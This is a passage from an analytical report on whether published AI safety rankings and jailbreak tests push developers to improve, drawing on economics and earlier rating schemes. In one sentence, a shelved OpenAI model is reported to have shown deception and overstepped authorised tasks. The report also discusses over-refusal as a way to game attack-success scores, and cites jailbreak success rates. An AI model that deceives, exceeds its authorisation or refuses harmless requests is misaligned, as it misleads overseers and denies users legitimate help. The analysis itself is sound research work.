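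Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. Its policy now lets it justify going ahead by comparing its models and safeguards with those of its rivals, although its board must approve if that comparison plays a major role. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta backed away from its own.

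The companies' reasoning has some merit. If one developer stops and the others carry on, they will still build the dangerous model, and the developer that stopped will have less money and influence to make it safer. But if every developer will pause only when the others do, nobody will pause first. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The grades hardly reflected this. In the same edition, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B- and Meta's from a D+ to a C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from a C+ to a C. Reviewers credited Anthropic with the most detailed framework of the nine, with defined thresholds, an officer responsible for the policy and outside reviews of its risk reports. These are improvements, but Anthropic weakened its most demanding promise and still received a better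 grade by documenting the rest more thoroughly. Other developers could learn from the index that thorough documentation can outweigh a weakened promise.

A letter grade probably could not have prevented the retreat. A leading developer that actually paused might lose months of sales and its lead, whereas publishing a whistleblowing policy costs very little. Consistent with this, the changes that companies made after the institute's advice were mostly inexpensive.

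### Objections to the index

Critics can first object that the publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for AI regulation. It organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. The institute responds that it leaves the grading to independent volunteer experts with no conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they use. This only partly answers the objection, because the institute still selects the experts, the indicators and the evidence.

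No company got more than a D+ in existential safety, the domain where the institute's outlook matters most. Leaving that domain out would raise Anthropic's overall grade from a C+ to a B-, but it would not change the order of the companies, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are only 0.01 points apart. The institute's priorities therefore make the whole industry look worse but do little to favour one company over another.

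The indicators that give credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing its statement on superintelligence are harder to defend. With equal weights, each would make up 1/6 × 1/10 of the overall score, or about 1.7%. Answering the survey would then count for almost as much as a model's results on all five HELM Safety tests. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the December edition, notes that Z.ai's chief executive had signed the statement.

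Another weakness is that reviewers can set their own weights. Two reviewers could read the same evidence and give different grades because one cares most about incidents and the other about test scores. The institute defends this as a way to use experts' judgement of what is most critical, but admits that it conflicts with consistency. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C came from seven Cs or from a mix of As and Fs. It could publish the range of grades in each domain without identifying the reviewers.

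The most serious objection is that the index rewards disclosure over safety. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing will look much like one that does no testing. The institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to take companies' official reports as truthful. Companies can fill the gaps by answering its survey, and those that ignore it bear some responsibility for their grades. Still, a low grade is weaker evidence of poor safety practice when a company discloses little.

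Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The complaint has some merit, because reviewers see a model without the filters a business might add, and the indicator on retraining counts against any company that releases its weights. But companies earn credit on another indicator for letting customers run a model privately, which only open weights make fully possible. Openness also cannot explain Mistral's test results. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, Mistral's model scored 0.40. DeepSeek and Z.ai also release their weights, and their models scored 0.78 and 0.94, the latter the highest of all.

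Because of these limits, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends using the index to judge how a supplier is governed rather than to rank products. That seems right, since a business choosing between two chatbots would learn more about jailbreaks from a test of the chatbots.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, grades only companies' published safety frameworks. It scores four equally weighted areas, including how a company identifies risks and who is responsible for acting on them. It also publishes the scores for the detailed criteria within each area, so anyone can recalculate a rating.

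In June 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 36%, OpenAI 34%, Meta 26%, Google DeepMind 22% and xAI 19%. The Future of Life Institute supplied these ratings to its own reviewers, who gave Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI all a D+. Differences between SaferAI's ratings are easier to trace because it uses fixed weights. Meta, for example, came ahead of Google DeepMind largely because it had published better models of how its systems might cause harm. But SaferAI rates frameworks, which state what a company intends to do, and does not measure whether the company follows its framework or whether its models resist attack.

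### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues started at Stanford University in October 2023, has a longer record. It checks whether a developer discloses each of 100 items about its main model, such as the data and computing power used to build it. A company with an unsafe model can still score well if it discloses enough of these items.

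In the first edition, ten developers averaged 37 points out of 100. The average rose to 58 seven months later, then fell to 40 by December 2025.

The rise is better evidence that scoring works than anything in the AI Safety Index's record. For the first edition, the Stanford researchers looked for public information themselves. For the second, they asked developers to report on each item, and each developer released previously unpublished information on about 17 items, on average. Because developers released it as part of the scoring, there is little doubt that the scoring prompted them.

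The later fall is harder to interpret. Part of it came about because the researchers had replaced some items with more demanding ones and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. xAI tied for the lowest score, 14. But disclosure also seems to have declined, and Stanford HAI found in 2026 that leading laboratories were "disclosing less".

One likely reason is that developers have to document each new model separately, and by the end of 2025 the leading developers had replaced the models they described in the spring of 2024. Much of the first improvement was gone within 19 months, even though the researchers were still scoring developers. Safeguards have the same weakness, since developers must also harden each new model against attack.

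## What economics and earlier public rankings predict

Economists have worked out when sellers should reveal how good their products are, and researchers have tracked what software companies, restaurants and surgeons did after someone published their results. This work suggests which AI developers are likely to respond to a bad safety score and what they are likely to fix.

### Why sellers might reveal quality unasked

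In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a theory in which sellers reveal their quality even when no law requires it. Suppose four developers sell models with attack success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Customers want a low rate but don't know which model has which rate. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average, 50%, for every model, so the developer at 20% gains by publishing. Customers then expect an average of 60% from the other three, so the developer at 40% publishes too. That raises the expected rate for the last two to 70%, so the developer at 60% publishes. Only the developer at 80% stays silent, and customers can infer that its model is the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

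Unravelling requires customers who care about the quality and treat silence as a bad sign. They must also be able to verify the information at no cost, as Jin and Leslie note in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003).

Most AI developers have not behaved this way, since few publish safety results. Companies in other industries also disclose less than the theory predicts, and the research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the reasons as one of the field's key questions.

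For AI safety, each of the conditions is doubtful. Many customers may not care much about misuse that harms other people. They also can't easily verify a developer's results or compare them with a rival's in-house tests. And people often fail to read silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player had private information and chose whether to share it with another. The informed players shared good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

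A head-to-head test helps customers check developers' safety claims and makes it harder for developers to stay silent about poor results, because an outsider publishes every model's result in the same format. But it cannot make customers care about misuse, and if they don't, even a perfectly accurate ranking gives a developer little commercial reason to improve.

### When a score measures only part of the quality

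Bengt Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, stronger rewards for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test results, for instance, may neglect whatever the test leaves out.

A simple model shows how this could affect AI safety. A safety team has 100 working days to divide between attacks used in a published test (m days) and all other attacks (u days). Each extra day on either task helps less than the one before, so the developer's gain is

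gain = (a + r) × √m + a × √u, with m + u = 100

Here a is the value of robustness to the developer without a ranking, and r is the extra value of a better published score. The gain is highest when

m/u = ((a + r)/a)²

Without a ranking, r is zero and the team spends 50 days on each task. If the ranking doubles the value of work on the published test (r = a), the team spends 80 days on the published attacks and 20 on the others, which protects the model better against the published attacks but worse against the others. The team would need 250 days in total, instead of 100, to keep spending 50 on the other attacks.

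The outcome could be better than this, because a bad score might persuade the company to give the team more time, and work on one kind of attack may help against others. The hardened model that HarmBench's makers built suggests this help would be only partial.

### Leaving last place without becoming safe

Another weakness of rankings, even when the test measures everything that matters, is that a developer can escape last place by improving only slightly. If six models had attack success rates of 100%, 96%, 85%, 65%, 35% and 25%, close to those in Cisco's test, the developer in last place could escape it by cutting its rate to 94%, which on a test of 50 requests means blocking three. Journalists would then name the developer at 96% as the worst, although an attacker would hardly notice a difference between the two models.

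The developer now in last place could respond by cutting its own rate to 92%. But if these two developers kept overtaking each other in steps of two points, it would take 43 retests for either to reach 10%. Luck could also change which of them ranks last, since 94% and 96% differ by only one request in a test of 50. The leader, at 25%, could let its rate rise to 34% and still come first.

With an absolute pass mark of 10%, by contrast, all six models fail, including the one that moves from 100% to 94%, and even the leader has a reason to keep working. But a pass mark gives no reward for going from 9% to 1%, and a developer at 100% may consider it out of reach and not try. Using several marks, such as letter grades, would reduce both problems.

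The level of the minimum score also matters. Before Los Angeles restaurants had to post hygiene grades, inspectors could not punish a restaurant that scored above 60, according to the magazine Choices. Only 25% of restaurants then had hygiene good enough for an A. The low minimum evidently gave most restaurants little reason to aim higher.

### Naming companies whose software misjudged faces

The closest precedent for head-to-head safety tests is a comparison of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In April and May 2017, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by gender and skin type. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error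 rates between 20.8% and 34.7%. No product's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They added two companies that the first test had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | In the first test? | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
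| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies in the first test released new versions within seven months of it. The photographs included about 270 darker-skinned women, so improvements this large cannot be due to chance.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos makes it less likely that the whole industry had solved the problem through ordinary technical progress, since these two companies should then have had low error rates as well. They could also have read *Gender Shades* and fixed their products before anyone tested them. Their results suggest that public information about a weakness has less effect on a company when the published scores are about its competitors.

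But Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can tell how much those two had improved. Buolamwini and Gebru picked Microsoft and IBM partly for their large investments in AI, which may also have made those companies quicker to fix a problem. A commentary in Communications of the ACM concludes that the retest "does not prove" that the first test caused the response. It also notes that Microsoft described changes to its training data and testing in a blog post after the results came out, which makes a causal link more plausible.

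Amazon's later record adds to the evidence. By October 2019 it had appeared in a published test and released a new version. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, then tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no public audit had covered, on 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. They compared accuracy across four groups, divided by gender and skin type. The table shows the gap between the best and worst group for three tasks, in percentage points:

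| Company | Guessing gender | Detecting a smile | Guessing age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 8.02 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 9.75 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 3.00 | 11.21 |

Microsoft's gap in guessing gender came from a single photograph, so its improvement carried over to new pictures. That would not have happened if Microsoft had only tuned its software to the parliamentarians. Clarifai's 19-point gap shows that the famous faces were not easy for every system, though they may still be easier than most.

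When guessing age, however, Microsoft's and Amazon's products had gaps of about 29 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may only motivate companies to fix the tasks that auditors test in public. This explanation fits Holmström and Milgrom's theory, but the gaps don't show that the companies moved effort away from age. Showing that would require earlier figures for the same task, and guessing age is harder for all three products. The results do show that the repairs to gender guessing had not removed the large gaps elsewhere.

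Several laws proposed in the United States at the time would have required such audits before face-analysis software could be approved. Raji and colleagues warned against treating the audits as proof that a product was safe. Microsoft's product would have passed a gender test with a nearly perfect score, even though its age estimates remained much less accurate for some groups.

### Restaurant grades and what they improved

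Los Angeles County introduced restaurant hygiene grade cards in January 1998, two months after a local television station used hidden cameras to film dirty kitchens. Inspectors already visited restaurants, but the cards let customers see the results in the window.

Jin and Leslie found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. They also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, a figure that officials and commentators elsewhere often cited when debating whether to adopt grades.

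The hospital result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the cards, so illness was already falling from an unusual peak. Using Jin and Leslie's method, they also found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but acknowledged that the decline was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties.

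Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to rule out more lenient inspections as the reason scores rose, so doubts about those figures make the higher scores less convincing too. There is still good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade when they see it at the moment of choosing, but weaker evidence that the product became safer. Similarly, a falling attack success rate doesn't show that fewer people are using AI to cause harm.

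Diners also have a personal stake in hygiene grades, because they risk food poisoning themselves. The grades are therefore a closer precedent for tests of agent hijacking, which can harm the model's own user, than for tests of whether a model helps someone harm a stranger.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were and also published results for individual surgeons.

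A surgeon can improve such a score by operating better or by choosing patients who are likely to survive. The adjustment does not remove the second option, because surgeons know more about their patients than the published statistics can capture. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested this by comparing trends among elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. Bypass patients in the two states became healthier by 3.74 to 5.30%, measured by the hospital care they had needed in the year before surgery. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals cannot easily turn away, showed no such shift.

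As a result, the sickest heart attack patients returned to hospital with heart failure more often, a rise of about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but gained little from them. Yet among patients who had bypass surgery, the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. Anyone who looked only at the published measure would have concluded that the report cards were saving lives.

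Dranove and colleagues did find that the report cards had one benefit. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. They measured only the first few years and note that the long-run effects could be positive, but they concluded that the report cards did more harm than good over that period.

Over-refusal is the likely counterpart in AI. A developer can lower its model's attack success rate by teaching the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or by having it refuse anything that looks risky. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about poisons, and ten of them intend harm. The developer tightens a filter, which cuts harmful compliance from 20% to 10% but raises the refusal rate for harmless questions from 1% to 11%. The chatbot now refuses one more person who intends harm and 99 more people with harmless questions, who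 might be nurses, farmers or worried parents. A ranking based on attack success rates would show the drop in harmful compliance but not the extra refusals of harmless questions.

Small tests make over-refusal more tempting. Dranove and colleagues point out that a few unlucky deaths could push a surgeon to the bottom of the rankings, which would hurt the surgeon more than equally good luck would help. A developer whose model faces a test of 50 requests has a similar reason to make it overcautious. But chatbot users know when a model has refused them and can switch to a rival, so a developer whose model over-refuses loses customers. Over-refusal should therefore be most common on subjects that testers care about but few paying customers ask about, such as dangerous biology.

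### Predictions to check against the record

If being named drives improvement, as the face-analysis tests suggest, developers that receive bad publicity should improve more than equally weak rivals that escape it. Cisco's test is a good case because DeepSeek got the headlines and Meta, with almost the same score, did not. DeepSeek's later models should have improved more than Meta's if publicity matters most, or by about the same amount if the score itself is enough. Developers outside the test, such as Mistral and Alibaba, could be a rough comparison group for separating either effect from general progress.

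Models should improve most on the published requests and known jailbreaks, and less on attacks that developers have not seen. Their resistance to hijacking should also improve faster than their refusal of harmful requests.

If a tester publishes only a ranking, developers at the bottom can be expected to make small improvements that move them up a place or two. If a tester sets a pass mark, scores should instead cluster just above it. In both cases, models are likely to refuse more harmless questions on the tested subjects, unless the tester also counts those refusals.

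Improvements should last longest where testers return often and without warning. Los Angeles restaurants receive two or three unannounced inspections a year, and the share with an A rose from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. After a single test, a developer has little reason to repeat the work for its next model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that even repeated scoring may not sustain improvements. Customers may also lose interest if rankings fluctuate. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which the effect of school grades on house prices faded over time because the grades varied partly at random. Tests with few requests should therefore lose influence sooner than tests large enough to give stable results.

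## What happened to models and companies after the tests

Earlier rankings suggest that companies fix problems when testers publish them by company name. Later results for the tested models could show whether AI developers did the same, but few testers have checked. Most publish one comparison, then move on to newer models, requests and attacks. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, began tracking models from 15 developers in 2025. Its article on the first results, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, says it did so partly because one-off outside evaluations "don't track changes over time".

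### What would count as evidence of pressure

If a model becomes harder to jailbreak after a bad score, the score may have had nothing to do with it. To show that it did, a tester would have to repeat the same test on later models, find that the developers named the first time improved more than those left out, and rule out other explanations for the difference. The comparison itself is a subtraction:

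effect of being named = change in named developers' ASR − change in other developers' ASR

Suppose the average rate falls from 80% to 40% among the named developers and from 80% to 60% among the others. The whole industry may have improved by 20 points for reasons such as better training methods, so naming would explain only the extra 20-point drop among the named developers. Even that drop could have another cause, such as lawsuits against several of them in the same year.

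No published study of AI safeguards appears to meet all three conditions. The retest of face-analysis software in *Actionable Auditing* came close, but it had no earlier scores for the companies that were not in the first test.

### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek got most of the bad publicity from Cisco's test, but it seems never to have replied publicly to Cisco or to the later tests by CAISI and FAR.AI. It also did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, according to Axios.

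DeepSeek came closest to replying to Cisco in the safety report of its R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in September 2025. The report does not mention Cisco, but it includes HarmBench results. On six public safety tests, R1 with DeepSeek's filter averaged 95.0 out of 100, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6) and o1 (93.6). Without the filter, R1 averaged 85.9, the lowest score in the comparison. The whole drop came from HarmBench, where R1's score fell from 89.3 to 35.0.

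DeepSeek's researchers attributed the low score to HarmBench's questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics, and wrote that R1 did consistently well on other kinds of harm. Those questions can explain only part of the result. They make up 100 of HarmBench's 400 text requests, so if DeepSeek used all 400, R1 could have lost at most 25 points on them, but it lost 65 in total. Cisco's attack also worked on every request Cisco tried, including those about cybercrime and misinformation.

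In the safety report, the researchers rely on the filter to deal with jailbreaks. According to the report's table, R1 with the filter rejected 87.3% of jailbreak requests and o1 rejected 79.8%, although the accompanying text swaps the two figures. The researchers singled out discrimination and harmful behaviour (which includes self-harm and invasions of privacy) for future safety work, but not jailbreaks.

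Press coverage of the tests may not be why DeepSeek published these details. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team clarified its account of R1's safety in response to peer reviewers' comments. The reviewers may have known about Cisco's result, but they would probably have asked about safety anyway. Chinese officials were also raising the subject. A standards body under China's internet regulator warned that releasing models openly would "complicate repairs" and help criminals train malicious ones, according to Open Source For You's *R1 And Qwen2.5 Models Susceptible To Malicious Jailbreaks, Says DeepSeek*.

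DeepSeek's next models did not improve steadily. NIST rated the May 2025 update of R1 as more secure than V3.1, which DeepSeek released three months later.

### What FAR.AI found in V4-Pro

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, published on 11 May 2026, tested V4-Pro, a DeepSeek model released more than a year after R1. V4-Pro refused every direct request, while R1 had given unsafe answers to 25% of direct questions in DeepSeek's own test. This looks like progress, although the two tests used different questions.

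The refusals almost disappeared under attack. FAR.AI tried three attacks, which it estimates would take about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest succeeded every time, and the other two each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Jailbreaking barely reduced the model's ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

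The 15-minute attack is evidence of how DeepSeek responds to publicity, because someone had already shared it on social media after writing it for an earlier model, V3.2. It worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have found the jailbreak by searching for posts about its own product, but the 100% success rate means it had not even partly fixed the weakness. By contrast, FAR.AI's random and hand-picked searches in July found no universal jailbreak for the newest Claude and GPT models.

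FAR.AI's testers reached V4-Pro through DeepSeek's API, where the company can change the filters at any time, though it cannot patch copies that people have downloaded. In the Nature paper, R1 gave unsafe answers to 4% of jailbreaks when tested with the filter that DeepSeek uses in its official services. Either that filter does not cover the API or the attacks got past it, so a business that pays for the API may not get the protection described in the paper.

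### Did DeepSeek improve more than Meta?

Headlines about Cisco's test focused on DeepSeek, although Meta's model scored almost the same. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on both companies' later models. The best substitute is Tong and colleagues' test, in which five old jailbreaks succeeded about 10% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2, 45% on its Speciale variant and 30% on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek therefore did better or worse than Meta depending on the DeepSeek model. Tong and colleagues did not test the earlier models, R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, so their results don't measure how much either company had improved.

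Comparing DeepSeek with companies that Cisco left out also doesn't show whether being named made a difference. On the HarmBench test reported in the AI Safety Index, DeepSeek rose from 0.47 with R1 to 0.68 with V4-Pro. In 2026 Mistral scored 0.47, the same as R1, while Alibaba scored 0.99. NIST found that GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, which was not in Cisco's test, was "potentially more robust" against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models NIST evaluated. If being named by Cisco affected DeepSeek, the effect was smaller than the differences between companies that Cisco never named.

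### Newer models, same order

Researchers at Appen, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, ran a better repeated test. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested four models with the 363 attacks that two of the researchers had earlier used on the models' predecessors. Twenty-six experienced testers had written the attacks to get help with illegal activities, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Each attack had a text-only version and a version with an image.

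The researchers ran every test in English and Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language, who didn't know which model had written each answer, gave a total of 52,272 ratings from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). Any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack, so the attack success rates include answers that a rater considered only mildly harmful.

Ford and colleagues report that three of the four model families improved, with Mistral's Pixtral falling from 62.4% to 41.2%. But the earlier study used only English, and the newer figure averages English and Spanish. Pixtral's new rate was much lower in Spanish, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The table uses only the English results:

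| Developer | Older and newer model | Text only | Text with image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 63.6% → 55.4% | 61.2% → 45.5% | 62.4% → 50.5% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 31.9% → 30.5% | 45.4% → 31.9% | 38.6% → 31.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 30.1% → 17.7% | 8.4% → 18.6% | 19.2% → 18.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.3% → 11.6% | 7.0% → 10.9% | 10.7% → 11.3% |

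The four developers ranked in the same order in every column. The gap between Mistral and Anthropic narrowed from about 52 points to 39, but Mistral's newer model was still far easier to attack than Anthropic's older one.

OpenAI's overall rate hardly moved because two large changes cancelled out. GPT-5 resisted text attacks much better than GPT-4o had, but image attacks succeeded more than twice as often. Claude's results show a weaker version of the same pattern. This could mean that both companies worked harder on text, which most published jailbreak tests use, or that the newer models read images better and so understood more of the attacks.

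Ford and colleagues suggest that Claude may have reached a floor for attacks that use a single fixed message. The floor may be partly due to the measurement, because a strict rater can find something mildly harmful in an answer that most people would accept. If so, Claude could improve further without its score improving.

The ranking changed in Spanish. Alibaba's Qwen Omni came last, with attacks succeeding 35.6% of the time, compared with 32.0% for Pixtral Large. GPT-5 (11.2%) and Claude (11.4%) were nearly equal. More lenient Spanish-speaking raters could explain why the rates for Pixtral and GPT-5 were lower than in English, but not why Qwen's was higher. A developer that works to improve its rank in an English test may therefore do little for people who use its models in other languages.

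This study uses the same attacks and comparable models, but it provides little evidence about the effect of public pressure. The earlier results came out in September 2025, after Mistral and OpenAI had released the newer models, so the developers must have had other reasons for whatever they changed. Pixtral Large, which shows the largest improvement in the table, dates from 2024 and so predates Cisco's test too. It is also much bigger than Pixtral 12B.

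### NewsGuard's audits before and after it named chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has run a longer series of tests that switched from anonymous to named results partway through. Its analysts ask the leading chatbots about false stories spreading online and count how often the chatbots repeat them. The tests measure accuracy more than safeguards, but they are a rare chance to see what happened when a tester began naming companies.

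NewsGuard moved from anonymous to named results in stages. DeepSeek was an early exception to the anonymity. In January 2025 its chatbot repeated false claims 30% of the time and gave no useful answer 53% of the time, ranking tenth of eleven, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek’s chatbot achieves 17% accuracy, trails Western rivals in NewsGuard audit*. That June, NewsGuard offered people who worked at AI companies a version of its May audit with the names included (NewsGuard, *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, 2025). On 4 September it published the August scores of ten chatbots by name. Its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, said NewsGuard had kept results anonymous to encourage companies to cooperate, but that "the stakes have grown too high" (NewsGuard, 2025).

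Euronews (2025) lists many of the scores for individual chatbots. Inflection's Pi made false claims in 57% of its answers, Perplexity in 47%, ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot in 40% each, Gemini in 17% and Claude in 10%.

The combined scores had been changing a lot before then. NewsGuard (2025) gives the June 2025 figures, and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives those for July. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives the score for January 2026, after the naming.

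| Audit | Repeated a false claim | Gave no answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 (the named edition) | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | Just over 28% | – | – |

The rate of false claims fell by about seven points after NewsGuard named the chatbots, but this is weak evidence that naming them caused the drop. The rate had risen by 15 points between July and August 2025, and in January 2026 it was the same as in June, when the results were still anonymous. NewsGuard had also added DeepSeek to the group since August.

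The questions also change every time. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that analysts test claims in the month when they are spreading. This stops developers from training on the questions, but it may make one month's false stories harder to recognise than another's. In June 2025, for example, many of the stories concerned the war between Israel and Iran, and reliable reports were slow to appear.

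Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. The published percentages are consistent with 30 answers per chatbot. Gemini's rate of false answers rose from 7% to 17% in a year, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). With 30 answers, that would be a change from two false answers to five, which could be due to chance. Perplexity's rate rose from 0% to 47%, and chance is unlikely to explain an increase that large.

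Samples this small also make the worst performers appear to improve in response to criticism. If ten chatbots all repeat false claims 35% of the time in the long run, and each gives 30 answers in a test, the unluckiest would repeat false claims in about 48% of its answers on average. It would get the worst headlines, and its rate would probably fall back towards 35% in the next test even if its developer had done nothing. NewsGuard could have detected this effect by naming five randomly chosen chatbots and keeping the other five anonymous for a few months as a comparison group, but it named all ten in the same edition.

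Whether chatbots got better or worse in the year before NewsGuard named them depends on how one counts refusals. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rise in false claims to the web search that developers had added. The chatbots stopped declining to answer and began to repeat what unreliable websites said. But they also corrected false claims more often, in 65% of answers, up from 51%. A developer could lower its chatbot's rate of false claims by going back to refusals, but users would learn less about the news.

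NewsGuard also sells testing services and data to AI companies, according to its page about the audits. A company that buys them after a bad score may well improve, in which case the publicity would have contributed to both the improvement and NewsGuard's sales. NewsGuard therefore has an interest in both bad scores and visible improvement.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a later test. NPR and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though some AI summaries in search engines did worse. In a May 2025 test, chatbots repeated or failed to counter claims from a Russian propaganda network 24% of the time. The two tests used different stories, so the apparent improvement could come from easier questions.

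### Customers' reactions

A bad safety score would cost a developer money if customers left, but customers did not abandon DeepSeek. NIST reports that downloads of its models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Cisco, Qualys, Enkrypt AI and NewsGuard had all published poor results for DeepSeek near the start of that period.

Downloads might have grown even faster without the test results, so the figure does not show that customers ignored them. The starting point was also low, because R1 came out on 20 January. Downloads are also a poor measure of purchases, since the same person can download a model many times and some downloaders are researchers who want to study its weaknesses. A better comparison would track weekly downloads of DeepSeek's models and a similar open-weight model before and after a bad test result to see whether they diverged.

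Still, growth on this scale means any customers lost were few compared with those drawn to a capable model that anyone could run for free. A company that runs the model for its own staff may have little reason to worry about jailbreaks, and one that offers it to the public can add a filter.

Some governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025 for reasons unrelated to jailbreak tests. Italy's data protection authority acted against its chatbot on 30 January, the day before Cisco published its test, because of how the company handled personal data. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices the following week for national security reasons. Both objections would have applied even if the model had resisted every jailbreak. There appears to be no procurement rule that sets a maximum attack success rate, and no survey in which buyers reported choosing a model because of its safety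 ranking.

Developers may care about their reputation even when sales hold up. DeepSeek's conduct suggests that it cares more about a reputation for ability than for safety, since it put effort into publishing good scores for reasoning and programming but left a public jailbreak unfixed. Its technical report on V4 presents the model as competitive with leading American ones, but CAISI found that V4 did worse on several tests that the report had left out.

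### Other reasons to improve safeguards

The clearest recent cases of developers holding models back did not follow a public ranking. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in its own alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model reportedly showed deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had not released the model, so no outside ranking could have embarrassed the company into shelving it.

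OpenAI may have expected outsiders to find the same faults after release. That pressure would not show up in a before-and-after comparison, because the bad score never appears. But a company with strict internal standards and no fear of outside testers would behave the same way, so it is impossible to tell from the decision which motive mattered.

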